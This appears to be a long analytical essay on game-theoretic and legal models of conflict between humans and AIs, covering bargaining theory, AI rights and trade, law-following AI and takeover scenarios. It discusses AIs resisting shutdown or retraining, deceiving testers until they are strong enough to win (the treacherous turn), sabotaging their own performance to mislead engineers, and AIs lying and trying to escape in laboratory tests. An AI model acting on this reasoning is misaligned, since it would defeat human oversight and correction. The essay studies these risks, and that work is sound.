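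AIs that expected a preventive attack might strike first. The risk depends on how much an attacker gains from surprise. In Powell's version of the model, no peaceful division is stable if striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of the stakes that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth and the sides are otherwise equal, this happens when whoever strikes first has more than a 62.5 per cent chance of winning. A surprise attack on computer networks might give an advantage that large, although no one has measured it. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often caused wars on their own, since even in July 1914 leaders did not reason as if one side would always want to attack. He thinks they mostly narrow the range of stable deals and so make other problems worse.

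Fear can also prevent a bargain. Baliga and Sjöström describe a case in which a surprise attack gives an advantage and a small minority of possible opponents would attack no matter what. Others prefer peace but would lose fairly little by fighting, so they attack in case they are facing one of that minority. Their willingness to attack alarms those who would lose more, and under some conditions everyone attacks, including those who strongly prefer peace.

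### Bargaining over power itself

Deals are especially hard to make when the thing in dispute would strengthen whichever side gets it. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon explains that the Finns did not trust him to stop there, because the islands would have put him in a better position to demand more. The refusal led to the Winter War.

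Goldstein sees the same problem in two likely disputes between people and AIs. One is over whether AIs may improve themselves, which would raise their odds of winning a later conflict. The other is over whether people may keep an off-switch. Accepting a working switch would weaken an AI, and people could then threaten to press it in order to renegotiate the rest of the agreement. People could promise never to press it, but they would always be tempted to break the promise, and the AI would know that.

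Goldstein says that no compromise on self-improvement is obvious, because allowing even a little would let the machines become a little more powerful. Powell's paper suggests that this is too pessimistic. He cites Fearon's result that two sides can keep making small concessions without ever fighting if each concession changes the odds only slightly. In Powell's own version, a concession is sure to bring war only if it produces a jump of at least d/(1 − d), the same 0.25 as before. People might therefore be able to negotiate over a modest increase in computing power if they were confident that it wouldn't lead to a much larger gain. An off-switch looks more like a jump, because it either works or doesn't, though an agreement could cover some systems and exempt others.

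Fearon notes that a rising state may also have an incentive to limit its own strength, or give some of it away, to avoid provoking an attack. In the two-round example, AIs whose growth would cut humanity's chance of winning to 0.2 would do better to stop at a level that left it at 0.4, if people could verify that they had stopped.

### Keeping a war limited

The last of Goldstein's three main causes has more to do with how far a war goes than with how it starts. Enemies often hold back. In the Korean War, China and the United States fought each other in Korea without attacking each other's home territory. Goldstein represents the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best to cooperate if the other does. The numbers show what one side receives:

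| | The other side holds back | The other side escalates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.4 | 0 |
| Escalate | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Both sides would rather fight a limited war than a total one, but the worst outcome for either is to hold back while the other escalates. If the other side holds back with probability r, restraint is worth 0.4r on average and escalation is worth 0.1 + 0.2r, so restraint is better only if r is above one half. For both to hold back, each side must therefore think the other is more likely than not to do so, and must expect the other to think the same about it.

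The economist Thomas Schelling, on whom Goldstein draws here, explained how enemies come to have such expectations without any agreement. They settle on focal points, which are solutions that stand out to both. When two people are offered a prize for naming the same positive number without conferring, they tend to say 1. In war, a shoreline stands out as a place to stop because any line further inland would be arbitrary. The rule against using nuclear weapons stands out because "none" is clearer than "a few". Schelling also stressed that these limits work best when both sides can break them, because an army has a reason to spare the enemy's cities if the enemy could destroy its own side's cities.

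Goldstein thinks that most of these limits would be missing in a war with AIs. If any AI can take part in the fighting, there may be no AI civilians for people to spare in return for AIs sparing human civilians. AIs may have no cities, farms or homeland, and their data centres may stand inside human cities, where people could not attack them without killing other people. Distance usually weakens an attacking army but may do little to hinder software. Retaliation in kind also requires each side to have something comparable to lose, and people have no obvious way to answer a biological attack with an equivalent attack on a program.

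Fearon thinks that a small number of parties could easily solve a stag hunt by talking, and Powell calls coordination failure a weak explanation for war unless there is a good theory of why the players end up with the worse outcome. But talking may not be enough with the payoffs in the table. A side that plans to escalate gets 0.3 if its enemy holds back and only 0.1 if the enemy escalates too, so it would also promise restraint. The enemy therefore can't tell from the promise alone whether the side making it plans to escalate.

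A more serious difficulty is that the game may not be a stag hunt. The table assumes that each side gains from the other's restraint. An AI with no civilians and no cities might gain nothing when people refrain from bombing such places, and would then have no reason to show restraint in return, however obvious the focal point. This objection is weaker if AIs have things they want to keep. People could threaten or spare their power supplies, chip factories and stored model copies, and some AIs might take no part in the fighting.

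### Goldstein's remedies

To address misjudged odds, Goldstein proposes better tests of militarily relevant abilities, more research into how AIs work internally, wargames, and AIs that analyse data in ways similar to human reasoning. This is a sensible place to start, because private information about strength is the kind that no bargaining procedure can fully overcome. But knowing more does not always make peace more likely. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. Accurate measurements would also show people how fast the AIs were gaining on them, which could prompt a preventive war like the one in the two-round example, where neither side misjudges the odds.

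His remedy for power shifts is to limit the growth of AI capabilities and prevent AIs from improving other AIs. The limit might have to be tight. In the example, over two rounds with the AIs setting the later terms, humanity's chance of winning a war can fall from 0.8 to 0.35 before war becomes the better choice. Over a long future in Powell's model, it can fall only to 0.55, so humanity would have to remain the likelier winner. The limit also has to bind every human developer, because a single firm or state that ignored it could cause the same shift. It would be easier to impose before AIs are strong enough to bargain, because after that it becomes another of the disputes over power that are so hard to settle.

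To create focal points, Goldstein suggests a clear distinction between civilian and military AIs, and perhaps AIs with physical bodies. He also borrows an idea that the physicist Leo Szilard published in 1955, in which each side announces in advance what it would destroy in response to an attack. For example, people might declare that if the AIs destroyed a given city, they would destroy a given computing cluster. But Goldstein also observes that the clusters may be inside human cities, where carrying out the threat would kill more people.

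His boldest proposal is to give AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, so that any war could centre on its borders. The territory would matter only if the AIs depended on it, since programs with copies elsewhere could lose it without much harm. But programs that existed only there would be vulnerable to a single attack, so they might refuse to move. Baliga and Sjöström describe another danger, named after Ethelred, the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave him alone. If wealth brings military power, each payment makes the next demand harder to refuse. They also report that a series of short-term deals can preserve peace when power rises smoothly with wealth, so people would probably do better to hand over land and computing power in stages than all at once.

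Goldstein also suggests bringing AIs into politics, either as citizens of existing democracies or through a democratic AI state. He bases this on the "democratic peace", the finding that democracies almost never fight one another. That finding comes from states with human voters, who risk their lives in wars and pay taxes to fund them, and it is unclear whether it would apply to voters who can be copied. If the number of AI citizens could double overnight, giving them the vote would create a new power shift. Another of his proposals, giving AIs property and contract rights to encourage trade, belongs to the view that law and trade would keep the peace.

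Some of these measures conflict. Goldstein recommends giving AIs varied designs and separate national loyalties so that they can't easily unite. He cites Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who can hold off a mob of twenty if its members fail to coordinate. But AIs that can't coordinate also can't sign a treaty as a group. An AI state could make promises on behalf of its members and punish those who broke them, but it would also be a far more capable enemy. Policymakers would have to choose which risk to accept.

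### What the model leaves out

The model treats humanity and the AIs as two rational parties, each making a single decision. Humanity has never acted as one party, and some AIs might side with people or fight each other. A deal between one government and one group of AIs might not bind anyone else. Divisions within a side can also cause a war that the side as a whole would be better off avoiding. Powell shows that leaders may choose to fight when victory improves their chances of staying in office, because they prefer a large share of a damaged country to a small share of an intact one. Goldstein worries that politicians might blame AIs for lost jobs and start a war as a diversion, as some scholars think Argentina's rulers did over the Falklands in 1982.

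The model also omits the kind of scruples Thorstad describes. Even a mild reluctance to break the law would widen the range of deals an AI would accept.

The model also assumes that the two sides can divide the stake. The textbook AI Safety Book lists indivisible stakes as a possible cause of conflict between people and AIs, and final authority over the world might be one example. Fearon thinks such cases are rare, since the parties can usually add money or other issues to the deal, or take turns. Powell argues that they are really problems of trust. If a war would give each side an even chance of winning the whole prize, both would do better to toss a coin for it instead. But the loser of the toss could still fight, and it is hard to imagine either side accepting a loss when the prize is control of the future.

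The range of possible deals also depends on how much each side would lose in a war. So far we have assumed that war destroys the same share of the prize for both, but an AI might not care about hospitals, farmland or human lives. If people lose a fifth of what they value and the AIs lose nothing, the range at even odds shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1. An AI that depended on the electricity grid and the chip industry might lose more than people did, which would widen the range.

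Goldstein confines his argument to AIs in the middle range of power, but the model does not require the two sides to be evenly matched. If the AIs had a 99 per cent chance of winning and the war still destroyed a fifth of the stake, both sides would prefer some deals to fighting, though humanity would get at most about 21 per cent of the stake. But Goldstein notes that the losses from conflict shrink as the gap in power grows, and a superintelligence that could win with almost no losses would gain almost nothing from a deal.

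Goldstein concludes that there is a significant chance of war but gives no probability, and the model can't produce one. Fearon admits that secrecy and the lack of an enforcer are constant features of international politics, so they cannot by themselves explain why only some disputes end in war. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon's paper, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. Most human rivals who keep secrets and distrust each other's promises remain at peace most of the time. Goldstein gives good reasons to think that people and AIs would find this harder, but how much harder depends on quantities nobody has measured yet, such as how quickly each side's odds of winning would shift and how much a war would destroy.

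## The view that law and trade would keep the peace

People who distrust each other still do business because courts enforce their contracts. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the same arrangement could prevent a war with AI. Peter Salib is a legal scholar, and Goldstein is the philosopher who developed the bargaining model of such a war. They want the law to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as it already lets companies do. Their argument assumes only that AIs respond to incentives and are strong enough to fight but not certain to win. It doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious or deserve rights.

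### Why attack pays under present law

An AI is now the property of its maker, which may copy, retrain or delete it. Salib and Goldstein think this gives a company a strong reason to get rid of any AI whose goals differ from its own. An AI that shares 40 per cent of the company's goals is worth much less to it than a replacement that shares 80 per cent. The AI can't pursue its other goals separately, because its time and earnings belong to the company. If it resists, the police and the courts will take the company's side. The company gets the benefit of replacing the AI, while most of the danger if the AI resists falls on everyone else.

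In their model, each side either attacks or ignores the other. A human attack is anything that stops AIs from pursuing their goals, including shutdown and retraining, and an AI attack is anything that stops people from pursuing theirs. Both sides aim for a permanent result, because half-measures invite retaliation. An AI that killed one chief executive to avoid shutdown would then have to face everybody else. The first number in each cell is the AIs' payoff and the second is humanity's:

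| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring the humans. Attacking is therefore better for the AIs whatever humans do, which makes it their dominant strategy. The same is true for humans, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

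Only the order of the payoffs matters, and that order assumes that the winner takes whatever survives, that attacking is better than waiting to be attacked, and that two attacks destroy more than one. If a one-sided attack gained the attacker only 2,500, perhaps because it destroyed things the attacker needed, neither side would want to attack a peaceful opponent. The game would then be a stag hunt, like Goldstein's choice between limited and total war. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. That makes it a good test for a remedy, but weaker support for their claim that war is the default.

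### Threats, treaties and a right to exist

Salib and Goldstein argue that a law punishing AIs for harming people would not deter an AI that already expects people to shut it down, because it has nothing left to lose. Criminal law has the same problem with a murderer who already faces execution and is deciding whether to kill the witnesses. The argument is weaker for an AI that people rarely shut down. In Saklakov's model, such an AI has a long future to protect, and a threat to that future could deter it.

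Humans and AIs could also sign a contract not to attack each other, but nobody could enforce it. If the AIs broke it and won, there would be no court left to hear the case, and perhaps no people left to bring it. Humans who broke it would likewise have destroyed the only party with a claim against them.

A ban on deleting AIs, shutting them down for good or changing their goals without their consent would do slightly better. Companies could still make an AI work all day, so people in this version of the model exploit AIs instead of attacking them. An AI that obeys gets 1,500, because the law protects it from the worst treatment, and the people exploiting it get 3,500. The AI obeys because rebelling would bring it only 1,000, and people keep exploiting it because leaving it alone would bring them only 3,000. This peace depends on people treating AIs badly, since an AI could get 5,000 by attacking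 if people left it alone.

The arrangement also breaks down if the payoffs change a little. In this example, exploitation produces 5,000 for the two sides to share. The AI must get more than 1,000 or it will rebel, and people must keep more than 3,000 or they would do better to leave the AI alone, so the total must exceed 4,000. Salib and Goldstein show that with a total of 3,999 no version of the ban can work, even though the two sides are still in a prisoner's dilemma without it. AIs would also have reason to doubt that the ban would last. Its benefits to AIs come at people's expense, so people would always be tempted to repeal it, especially if they feared that AIs were growing stronger.

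### How contracts change the game

Without a court to enforce it, a sale is a small-scale prisoner's dilemma. In Salib and Goldstein's example, the buyer and the seller each get a payoff of 1 if the sale falls through and 3 if it goes ahead. But a buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5 and leaves the seller with nothing, and a seller who takes the money and keeps the goods also gets 5. Neither can trust the other, so there is no sale. If the victim can sue, the cheat gets only 2, less than the 3 from an honest sale, so both sides keep their word.

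AIs could use contracts to get what they want a little at a time. Almost any goal takes computing power, and people own the computers. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time to use as it likes, and then make another deal of the same kind. A court can enforce a vaccine contract because the court would still exist after a breach.

Each deal is tiny compared with the 5,000 from a successful attack, but an attack can happen only once and trade can continue. At 3 per deal, 1,667 deals are worth 5,001. If the two sides expect to make at least that many, the game becomes:

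| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs trade | 0 / 5,000 | over 5,000 / over 5,000 |

With contract rights, trade is the best reply to trade, so peace is an equilibrium. But Salib and Goldstein go too far when they say that these rights could make cooperation the dominant strategy. If the other side attacks, fighting back still brings 1,000 and trading brings nothing, so mutual attack is also an equilibrium. Contracts have turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each side needs some confidence that the other will trade.

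They do not work out how much confidence, but it follows from their payoffs. Suppose that future trade is worth V to each side, and that one side thinks the other will trade with probability r. Trading is then worth rV, and attacking is worth 5,000r + 1,000(1 − r). Trading is better only if

r > 1,000 / (V − 4,000).

| Deals expected | Value of trade, V | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
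| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 9% |

When trade is worth barely more than conquest, the slightest doubt about the other side is enough to start a war, but with three times as much trade, peace survives much more suspicion. Salib and Goldstein suggest that law can also help by serving as a focal point.

The result also depends on how patient the AI is. They leave out discounting because it would generally just raise the number of deals required, but sometimes no number of deals would be enough. If each deal is worth 99 per cent as much as the one before it, an endless series of deals at 3 each is worth only 300, far short of 5,000. With these figures, trade wins only if an AI values each deal at more than 99.94 per cent of the one before. Patience makes an AI more peaceful here because it can expect to keep its future if it behaves, whereas it made Saklakov's AI more dangerous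 because that AI had a long future to lose if it was switched off.

The trade can also keep the peace only if it has no known end. On the last deal, each side would gain more from an attack worth 5,000 than from a sale worth 3. Expecting the other to attack then, each would want to attack one deal earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every deal back to the first. Past deals give neither side a reason to hold back, so future deals must always be worth more than an attack.

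Contract rights alone would be of little use to AIs. If AIs couldn't own property, their owners or a government could take whatever they earned. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent until foreign merchants grew reluctant to deal with anyone in Portugal. If AIs couldn't sue over deliberate damage, people could threaten them into accepting bad terms. Salib and Goldstein would not let AIs copy or improve themselves freely, since either could upset the balance of power very quickly. They would also deny AIs full privacy so that people could see how strong the AIs were. They take no firm position on votes for AIs.

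Some evidence suggests that trade makes people less violent. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. The trial provides the best evidence of cause and effect here, but it measured votes rather than violence. Major trading partners have also gone to war, as Britain and Germany did in 1914. In all these cases both sides were human, so neither could expect to do without people altogether.

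### Shared law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson made an older version of the case in *Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson, 2009), which asks readers to imagine having to choose a new country to live in. Most would look for a place where they could prosper without fear of robbery, and would care much less about how its people answered surveys on values. Hanson thinks people should choose future robots the same way. While robots are about as capable as people, capable and law-abiding ones will make the best partners. When robots are vastly more capable, people will be like retirees abroad, with few skills to sell but an income from what they own. People will then need robots to respect their property, and he expects robots to do so if they rely on the same law to keep the peace among themselves.

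Hanson's view is more ambitious than Salib and Goldstein's because his retirees don't have to be useful to anyone. But it is not obvious why powerful robots would go on respecting the property of people who contribute nothing. *Might Law Save Us from Uncaring AI*, a blog post that develops Hanson's claim, argues that law could restrain robots even if they didn't care about people. It treats law as a commitment by a very large group to side with the victim whenever the strong attack the weak. A robot that wanted to rob humans would need a majority, measured by power, to change sides at the same moment. Every robot it approached would have a reason to report the plot, because other robots might punish those who kept quiet. Even a plot that was sure to succeed would set a precedent, and robots that joined in might belong to the next minority to be robbed.

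The post also says this protection could fail if one AI were stronger than everyone else combined, because it would need nobody's agreement. A clear line between humans and robots is dangerous too, because robots could rob the humans and trust one another to stop there. The post therefore favours a wide variety of robots and human-robot mixtures under a single law, and warns against separate laws for separate groups. That is hard to reconcile with Salib and Goldstein's plan, which would deny AIs rights to privacy and reproduction that people have. Nearly all the evidence on how well law works comes from societies whose members have some sympathy for one another, so it is hard to know how well it would work without kindness.

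Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, argued in a 2024 essay that people should consider granting AIs freedom. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) summarises his case as follows. An AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them, and people who care only about consumption can be satisfied with little. An AI with limited wants would therefore gain little from a war, and could pay people off for less than it would cost to fight them. This argument is much less reassuring if the AI has a goal that can use up any amount of land and energy.

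### What people would have left to sell

Salib and Goldstein accept that their plan fails if people have nothing to offer AIs. Selling land and minerals would keep trade going only until AIs had bought what they wanted, so in the long run human work has to stay valuable. They think comparative advantage could keep it valuable even if AIs become better than people at every job.

In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, while her accountant, Betty, takes an hour and charges $300. But Alice can earn $500 in that half hour, so she is $200 better off hiring Betty, even though she could do the job faster herself.

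They also imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. Suppose, with invented figures, that it finds 100 primes per hour of chip time and needs two hours of chip time a day to steer a robot that maintains its servers. By doing its own maintenance, it gives up 200 primes a day. A human technician is slower but uses no chip time. If she does the day's maintenance in return for medical research that takes the AI half an hour of chip time, the AI gives up only 50 primes, a gain of 150. If the AI became ten times faster at everything, the maintenance and the research would each take a tenth of the time, but it would find ten times as many primes per hour, so hiring her would still gain it 150 primes.

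Suppose that electricity is scarce instead of chips. The robot uses 10 kilowatt-hours a day, and the technician needs 30 for food, heating and everything else. Employing her instead of the robot uses 20 more kilowatt-hours, which the AI could have used to find primes. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI in this position would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. Mohseni points out that Noah Smith, an economics writer who has made a similar case for human jobs, allows the same exception.

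Comparative advantage shows that an AI can do better by trading with people than by ignoring them, but the AI might do better still by taking their land and power stations. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. The prime-hunting AI will never pay the technician more than 200 primes' worth a day, and if that doesn't cover the cost of keeping her alive, she can't do the job. Mohseni gives the example of horses and mules in the United States, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

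### Peaceful but worse off

Mohseni asks when dealings between humans and AIs leave both better off than they would be without each other, a relationship biologists call mutualism. In the model, people and AIs divide one unit of resources, and people get a share x. The AIs are fully productive only if people get enough to maintain the labour and institutions on which the AIs depend. Otherwise, the AIs produce only a fraction θ as much from the same resources. θ ranges from 0, where AIs can produce nothing without people, to 1, where they produce just as much without people as with them.

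An AI that doesn't care about people can either make a deal that gives them a share x of the resources and keep 1 − x at full productivity, or have all the resources without people at productivity θ. It prefers the deal only if x is less than 1 − θ, so that is the most people can get by trade alone.

Human welfare in the model is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources people hold and s is how productively they can use them. Before AI, people hold everything and s is 1, so welfare is about 0.63. If AI technology raises s to 4, people need only a quarter of the resources to live as well as before. If a quarter is also enough to keep them working, trade can leave both sides better off as long as θ is below 0.75. This condition doesn't depend on how capable the AIs are, because greater capability raises what they produce with people and without them in the same proportion. An AI a thousand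 times more capable could be a good trading partner if it still needed people for most of what it did.

Even an AI that depends on people completely might leave them worse off than before. Mohseni proves that as the AIs' bargaining power approaches its maximum, people end up with either what they would have if talks broke down or what it takes to keep them working, whichever is larger. Suppose that people had a welfare of 0.63 before AI, that a breakdown would halve that to 0.32, and that a tenth of the resources is enough to keep them working. That tenth gives them a welfare of 0.33, so they will accept the deal. Both sides prefer it to a breakdown, and people lose nearly half their welfare without any violence.

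Workers do even worse when many of them sell the same thing. Mohseni shows that if AIs can buy an input from several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have had with no deal. The advantage goes to whoever controls something scarce, such as the supply of chips. This matters for Salib and Goldstein, who hope for billions of separate agreements between AIs and people.

People could also defend their share by threatening damage. If the AIs were fully independent, people would have to be able to destroy more than a quarter of what the AIs could produce to keep the quarter they need. Salib and Goldstein mention one such threat, a "dead hand" system that would automatically destroy resources valuable to AIs after a takeover. But if AI output grows while the damage people can do stays the same, that damage becomes a smaller fraction of the output and the threat becomes a weaker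 deterrent.

People might see all this coming and stop AI development. In Mohseni's result on commitment, people can either freeze progress and keep their present terms, or let AIs become more capable and independent and then bargain again. If the present deal is worth 0.7 to people and they expect only 0.33 from the next one, they will stop development, even if progress could have given them 0.8 and made the AIs better off too. If the AIs could bind themselves in advance to the better terms, people would let progress continue. This is the familiar problem of shifting power, except that people respond by halting development instead of starting a war. Mohseni adds that such a commitment would have to bind an AI that might later outwit whoever enforces it, and that people should seek the commitment while AIs still need them.

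Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that AIs will grow more independent. If new kinds of human work keep appearing, θ might never reach 1. The model does not predict war either, since it compares peaceful deals with life before AI, and people can become poorer without anyone attacking them. Mohseni agrees that an AI could leave people alone if it could get what it wants without taking anything from them. Salib and Goldstein already exclude AIs so powerful that they need nothing from people, though they think comparative advantage could keep even a superintelligence dependent on people for a long time. The main disagreement is therefore about how long AIs will depend on human work, which neither model can predict.

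### Would property arm the AIs?

An AI that could earn money might spend it on preparing for war. Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, call this a serious concern but think it less likely than it first seems. An AI with wealth and contracts can be fined, so unlike an AI with nothing to lose, it would have a reason to obey if the law forbade it to buy weapons, redesign its own mind or run influence campaigns. Salib and Goldstein add that AIs would lose the incentive to keep the peace only when people have no meaningful comparative advantage left.

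This is a reasonable answer for weapons, which an AI doesn't need for ordinary business. It works less well for computing power, which the AI in their example wants as payment and which would also make it stronger in a war. AIs would also probably be richest just when people had least left to sell. By the time trade no longer gave AIs a reason to avoid a war, years of lawful trade could have equipped them to fight one. A cap on how much computing power AIs may own would reduce the danger, but it would also limit what people could offer them.

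### AIs built to obey the law

A rival proposal, made in *Law-Following AI* (2025) by Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, is to build AIs that obey human law for its own sake, even when they would gain by breaking it. Such an AI would not rob people even if it were certain to get away with it, so people's safety would not depend on having something to sell.

In the discussion under *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier post on the idea, a critic asks whether it would be better to write what people want directly into an AI's goals. A defender answers that people have long experience of embedding their values in law, and that public deliberation can change the law, which could then change the limits on the AI. The critic wonders how this would work for something no legislator has imagined, such as copying a human mind into a computer.

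Obedience to law leaves people unprotected in other ways. Asimov's robots followed the wording of their three laws and still took authority away from people, and human law is much longer and less consistent. Legislators also wrote it for people, who can't copy themselves or work all night. Even if obedience prevented a war, an AI that obeyed every statute could outbid people for land and electricity until they could no longer afford to live.

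The proposals remove different assumptions of the war scenario. Salib and Goldstein leave the conflict between human and AI goals in place. They try to make the law worth obeying for AIs, and to replace a single treaty that nobody could enforce with many small deals that courts can. Hanson's argument also depends on AIs not uniting against people, since otherwise no law-abiding majority would exist to protect anyone. Law-following AI directly prevents lawbreaking, but does so by changing the AI's goals. Mohseni counts any such constraint inside an AI as a form of alignment, so the proposal works only if developers can train AIs to respect the law and check that the training worked.

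The proposals are compatible. An AI might respect the law and also have property to lose, and it would then turn against people only if both its training failed and trade collapsed. If training worked in most AIs but not all, the law-abiding ones could help people restrain the rest, and would form the majority that Hanson's argument requires.

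## The view that humans would lose without a war

The bargaining model and the plans for law and trade both assume a period in which AIs are strong enough to fight people but can't be sure of winning. Some people who take AI takeover seriously doubt there will be such a period, because they expect a superintelligence to hide its aims until it could win at once. Others think people will hand over control lawfully and gradually.

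### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a scenario in which machines gradually take over driving, factory work and some of the fighting in wars. There are accidents, but each generation of machines is more reliable than the last, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then test a much more general AI in a sandbox, a closed computer environment. After it cooperates and shows good judgement there, they release it, and it takes over.

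Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning or provocation once it is strong enough. Before then, it may cooperate better as it gets smarter. In this scenario, researchers' earlier tests are accurate, but they measure only how the AI behaves when it could not win.

Such tests may reveal little. Suppose an honest AI passes every test, and engineers initially think there is a 10 per cent chance that their AI is deceiving them. If a deceptive AI would fail one test in a hundred on average, the engineers should lower their estimate to about 4 per cent after a hundred passes. But their estimate should stay at 10 per cent, even after a million passes, if a deceptive AI would never fail.

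Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly. An AI might accept being shut down if it expected its makers to give the next model similar goals. It might even malfunction on purpose, to teach the engineers a false lesson that made them trust its successor more. An AI could also turn treacherous without having planned to from the start. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it does this by being helpful and earning money, but once it is clever enough, it thinks of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. If it isn't yet strong enough to get away with this, it hides the idea.

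### "Superintelligences don't give warning shots"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) take a similar view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think current methods of building AI would give a superintelligence strange goals that its makers neither chose nor foresaw. In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the book's online supplement, they write, "The issue is not malice, but indifference." In *Will there be warning shots*, another part of the supplement, they argue that humanity has essentially lost as soon as a rogue superintelligence exists, and that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy first attempt that gave people time to organise.

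They are confident about the outcome because they expect a superintelligence to be far more capable than people. MIRI's Malo Bourgon, on the podcast Clearer Thinking, compares its advantage over people to people's advantage over ants. He expects it to develop technologies that are hard to imagine now, which would probably give it a decisive advantage over everyone else. Goldstein accepts that his model of war would not apply in such a case. Some of his critics go further and object that nobody can negotiate with an AI disaster, any more than with a hurricane or an asteroid. The comparison is only partly right. Unlike a hurricane, a superintelligence could respond to an offer, though it might have no reason to, and it could also study human defences and look for a way round them.

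Thompson (2025) uses an economic model to argue that even a misaligned superintelligence might choose not to destroy people. If several superintelligences competed, people could flee from the worst to a milder one. A single superintelligence would have a stake in everything people produced, so it would gain more by taxing them than by ruining them. Suppose, with invented figures, that people produce 100 a year and that a superintelligence could seize 400 at once by destroying them. If it instead takes half their output each year, and values each year's tax at 95 per cent of the previous year's, the tax is worth 1,000 to it, more than the 400 it could seize.

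But if the superintelligence's own machines could produce 120 a year from the same land and energy, it would do better to replace people than to tax them. Like the case for trade, Thompson's argument therefore depends on AIs continuing to need human work. He calls the superintelligence that taxes people a "rational autocrat". People would survive under its rule, but they would have lost control without a war.

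### How long the two sides might be evenly matched

The argument for instant defeat is much weaker if AIs grow strong slowly and in plain view. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) divides Yudkowsky and Soares's case into four claims that must all be true, the first being that current techniques can reach superintelligence. Even if they can, the argument also depends on how quickly AIs improve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) contrasts a gradual takeoff, in which capabilities improve continuously and observably, with a rapid one, in which AIs automate AI research and compress years of progress into months or weeks.

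If each side's chance of winning a war is proportional to its strength, the AIs have a 25 per cent chance when they are a third as strong as humanity and a 75 per cent chance when they are three times as strong. If the two sides count as evenly matched between those points, the AIs' strength grows ninefold while they are evenly matched, which takes a little over three doublings. That period lasts about three years if their strength doubles every year, but only about three weeks if it doubles every week, in which case governments might not agree on what was happening before it ended.

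A superhuman AI might still lack the physical means to defeat humans, however. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports the sceptics' point that even the most brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they have much effect. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of public arguments about AI risk, records the similar claim that physical and infrastructural limits would prevent a fast takeover. An AI that became superhuman overnight might need months to acquire factories or weapons. This delay makes a period when humans and the AI are evenly matched more likely, but only if people notice the AI preparing. Its capabilities could also jump inside a laboratory long before it was widely used, so people outside might see nothing unusual.

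Several AIs would find it harder than one to keep their hostility secret. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) distinguishes between worlds with one dominant AI, a few competing AIs, and almost infinitely many AIs. If ten AIs were secretly hostile and each had a 90 per cent chance of staying hidden, there would be about a 35 per cent chance that all ten would stay hidden. This assumes that their chances are independent, which would not be true of copies of the same model.

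Some AIs may also be unable to wait for better odds. In the extension of Saklakov's model, an AI that expected people to shut it down soon had a reason to attack even if it would probably lose. Bostrom's answer, that it might be content to leave the task to a successor, works only if the successor shares its goals. Failed attacks by such AIs could therefore alert people to the danger while humans were still strong enough to act.

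Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would make good use of such a warning. If a terrorist used an AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, AI companies might conclude that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. They also point out that governments did not stop the research that makes viruses more dangerous after Covid-19, even though experts could not rule out that a laboratory leak had started the pandemic. They say people collectively shrugged when AIs lied and tried to escape in laboratory tests.

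That was in August 2025, when those incidents had mostly done little harm outside the laboratory. An AI that openly attacked people would be much harder to explain away than a terrorist who used an AI. Covid shows that a disaster doesn't reliably lead to the right policy, but not that people would fail to recognise an enemy attacking them.

If people noticed the AI's rise in time, war would become possible again, and belief in the treacherous turn could make it more likely. Someone who thinks a growing AI will kill everybody once it is strong enough has an overwhelming motive to attack it first, however well it behaves. The argument that there will be no war is therefore most convincing when the rise is fast or well hidden, because a slow and visible rise would produce the shift in power that makes preventive war attractive.

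### Losing control lawfully

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humans could lose control without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or any plot by AIs. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but more because these systems have always needed people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Even harmful ideologies have tended to die out if they ruined the communities that held them.

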